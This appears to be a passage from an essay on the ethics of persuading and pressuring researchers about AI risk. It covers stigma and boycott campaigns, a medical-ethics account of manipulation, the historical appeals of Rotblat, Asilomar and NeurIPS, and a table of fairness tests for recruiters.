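An alignment researcher at OpenAI joined the discussion as one of the people Miller wanted to stigmatise. The researcher took AI risk very seriously and had ordered Soares's book, but said the thread did not make them want to talk to people with such views. By then other commenters had brought up Adolf Eichmann, one of the main organisers of the Holocaust, in which much of the researcher's extended family had died. This is only one person's reaction, and people facing a boycott have an obvious reason to say it won't work, but the discussion had put off someone who agreed with its participants about a good deal.

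Holly Elmore had already told people in AI companies to quit. In a farewell post on the EA Forum, she went further, saying she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab, though they could still contact her for help with leaving. She also told EA members to be ashamed of their complicity. A reader who had given $30,000 to her campaign, PauseAI, partly because of her earlier posts, replied that writing off people like them was a bad idea. Elmore applied her standard to herself too, calling it hypocritical to tell people they couldn't change AI companies from inside while she was still trying to change EA from inside.

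*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 essay, gives a different reason to avoid such language. People who believe that another group wants to destroy them stop looking for agreements that would benefit both sides. Telling people that they are enemies can therefore make them act that way, which leads to conflict and makes a catastrophe more likely. The essay accepts conflict in which people disagree sharply while looking for a solution. Its main example is a public message in which Yudkowsky told the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, that the leaders of AI companies would throw him away if they could.

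One reader objected that if one group already treats another as an enemy, the second may be safer knowing it. Another said that nobody looks for a mutually beneficial deal with a mad scientist running deadly experiments on people without their consent. Someone else feared that people who tried to avoid enmity would shade the truth. These are good objections to a general rule against naming enemies, and the essay claims only to describe one harmful effect, which it doesn't measure or weigh against the benefits.

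For recruiting, however, its argument is much stronger. Miller mainly wants to deter people from building advanced AI, and stigma could do that even if everyone who felt it came to hate the campaigners. But a recruiter needs the researcher's help. As a useful compromise, one of Miller's critics suggested calling the work evil, if one thinks it is, but not the person. Another reader of the enmity essay worried that calling people evil may lead them to act that way.

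Miller later agreed that the stigma should not extend to people who develop self-driving cars or other narrow systems. That standard would exempt most academic ML researchers.

### What people with power owe to students and employees

A fourth view is that on questions where experts disagree, students and employees should be free from pressure to take a side. The best case for this starts from the power one person has over another. The medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagined a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden and her colleagues count this as manipulation, even though the patient needs the drug.

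A professor who lets a doctoral student see that the wrong research topic will be a disappointment is in a similar position, and may also control the student's funding and write their references. The same is true of a supervisor who sneers at AI safety. Either kind of pressure also makes the student's agreement less informative, because nobody can tell whether the student was persuaded or only wanted to please.

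The comparison with medicine is limited because a patient who refuses a drug mostly risks their own health, while dangerous AI could harm people who never agreed to it. People aren't normally entitled to impose a risk on everyone else just because experts disagree about its size. So the fourth view is convincing as a restriction on how professors, managers and paid organisers treat people who depend on them. But it doesn't give anyone a right to avoid hearing the argument, and it offers executives of a frontier AI company little protection from moral pressure.

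### Earlier appeals to scientists

Scientists have made moral appeals to one another before. The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls asking to leave in late 1944, once it was clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Holdren's *Retrospective* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

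Rotblat could hardly have pressured his colleagues, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. Colleagues who shared some of his concerns told him why they were staying, most often because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the project and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

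He then changed his own research to medical physics, and later helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss the nuclear threat. Some of his old Manhattan Project colleagues came. They could take part without first agreeing that they had been wicked, and he had already given up the work he objected to. He also didn't claim to be better than them. Forty years later he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if the same situation arose. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

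Molecular biologists made a more specific request in 1974, when Paul Berg and several colleagues publicly asked researchers to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions suited to the risk. Researchers broadly respected the pause. It was temporary, it covered a short list of experiments, and the people asking for it worked in the field and stopped too. James Watson had signed the original request but opposed the restrictions at Asilomar, and later said he regretted supporting the pause.

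In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS required authors to describe the broader impact of their research, including possible harms. Unlike the appeals by Rotblat and Berg, this was compulsory, but the organisers accused nobody, and authors who thought the question irrelevant could say so. Some welcomed the chance to think about it. Others, especially theorists, found it a burden or thought they could only speculate, and many statements were generic. The next year the organisers dropped the separate statement and included the question in a checklist. Researchers seem to have objected more to having to answer when they had little to say than to the moral question itself.

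### A test for recruiters

Recruiters can check most methods by asking whether the method would still work if it were fully disclosed, whether the listener can refuse without penalty, whether the speaker says how uncertain the claims are, and whether the speaker meets the standard they apply to the listener. The table applies these tests to a poster like Hobbhahn's, the kind of scripted and recorded conversation that Hawking criticised, and an imaginary public attack on a doctoral student.

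| Question | Open poster introducing AI safety | Scripted private talk, logged in a database | Public denunciation of a doctoral student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Refusal without penalty? | Yes, by walking past | Usually, though the student may fear losing a friend | No |
| Uncertainty stated? | Depends on the conversation | Depends on the script | Probably not |
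| Same standard? | Easily met, since it demands little | Only if the organiser would accept such a file on themselves | Depends on the accuser's own work |

The poster is a fair way to recruit because people can see what the conversation will be about before it starts. It could still become unfair if the person standing beside it exaggerated, or followed people around the room after they had heard enough.

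The scripted talk is unfair mainly because the student doesn't know about the script or the notes. The organiser could fix this fairly easily by saying at the start that they are using a guide, asking permission to keep notes, and letting the student see or delete them. Some students would refuse to have notes kept, and the organiser would have to accept that.

The denunciation passes the test of disclosure, because everyone can see what the accuser is doing, but disclosure is not enough to make pressure fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are often obvious to the people they target. The penalty makes the denunciation unfair. A student has a reputation to build and a supervisor to keep happy, and probably makes very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Strong public criticism of a frontier company's chief executive is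 much easier to justify, because executives make the important decisions, know more about the risk and can answer back.

The recruiter could do better than denounce the student with the cheaper training method. They could say they are frightened of what such methods might lead to, explain why, and admit they may be wrong about how much one paper matters. They could ask who is likely to use the method and whether the student has thought about keeping some details private. If the student listens and decides to publish everything anyway, the recruiter can say they think this is a mistake and still invite the student to lunch.
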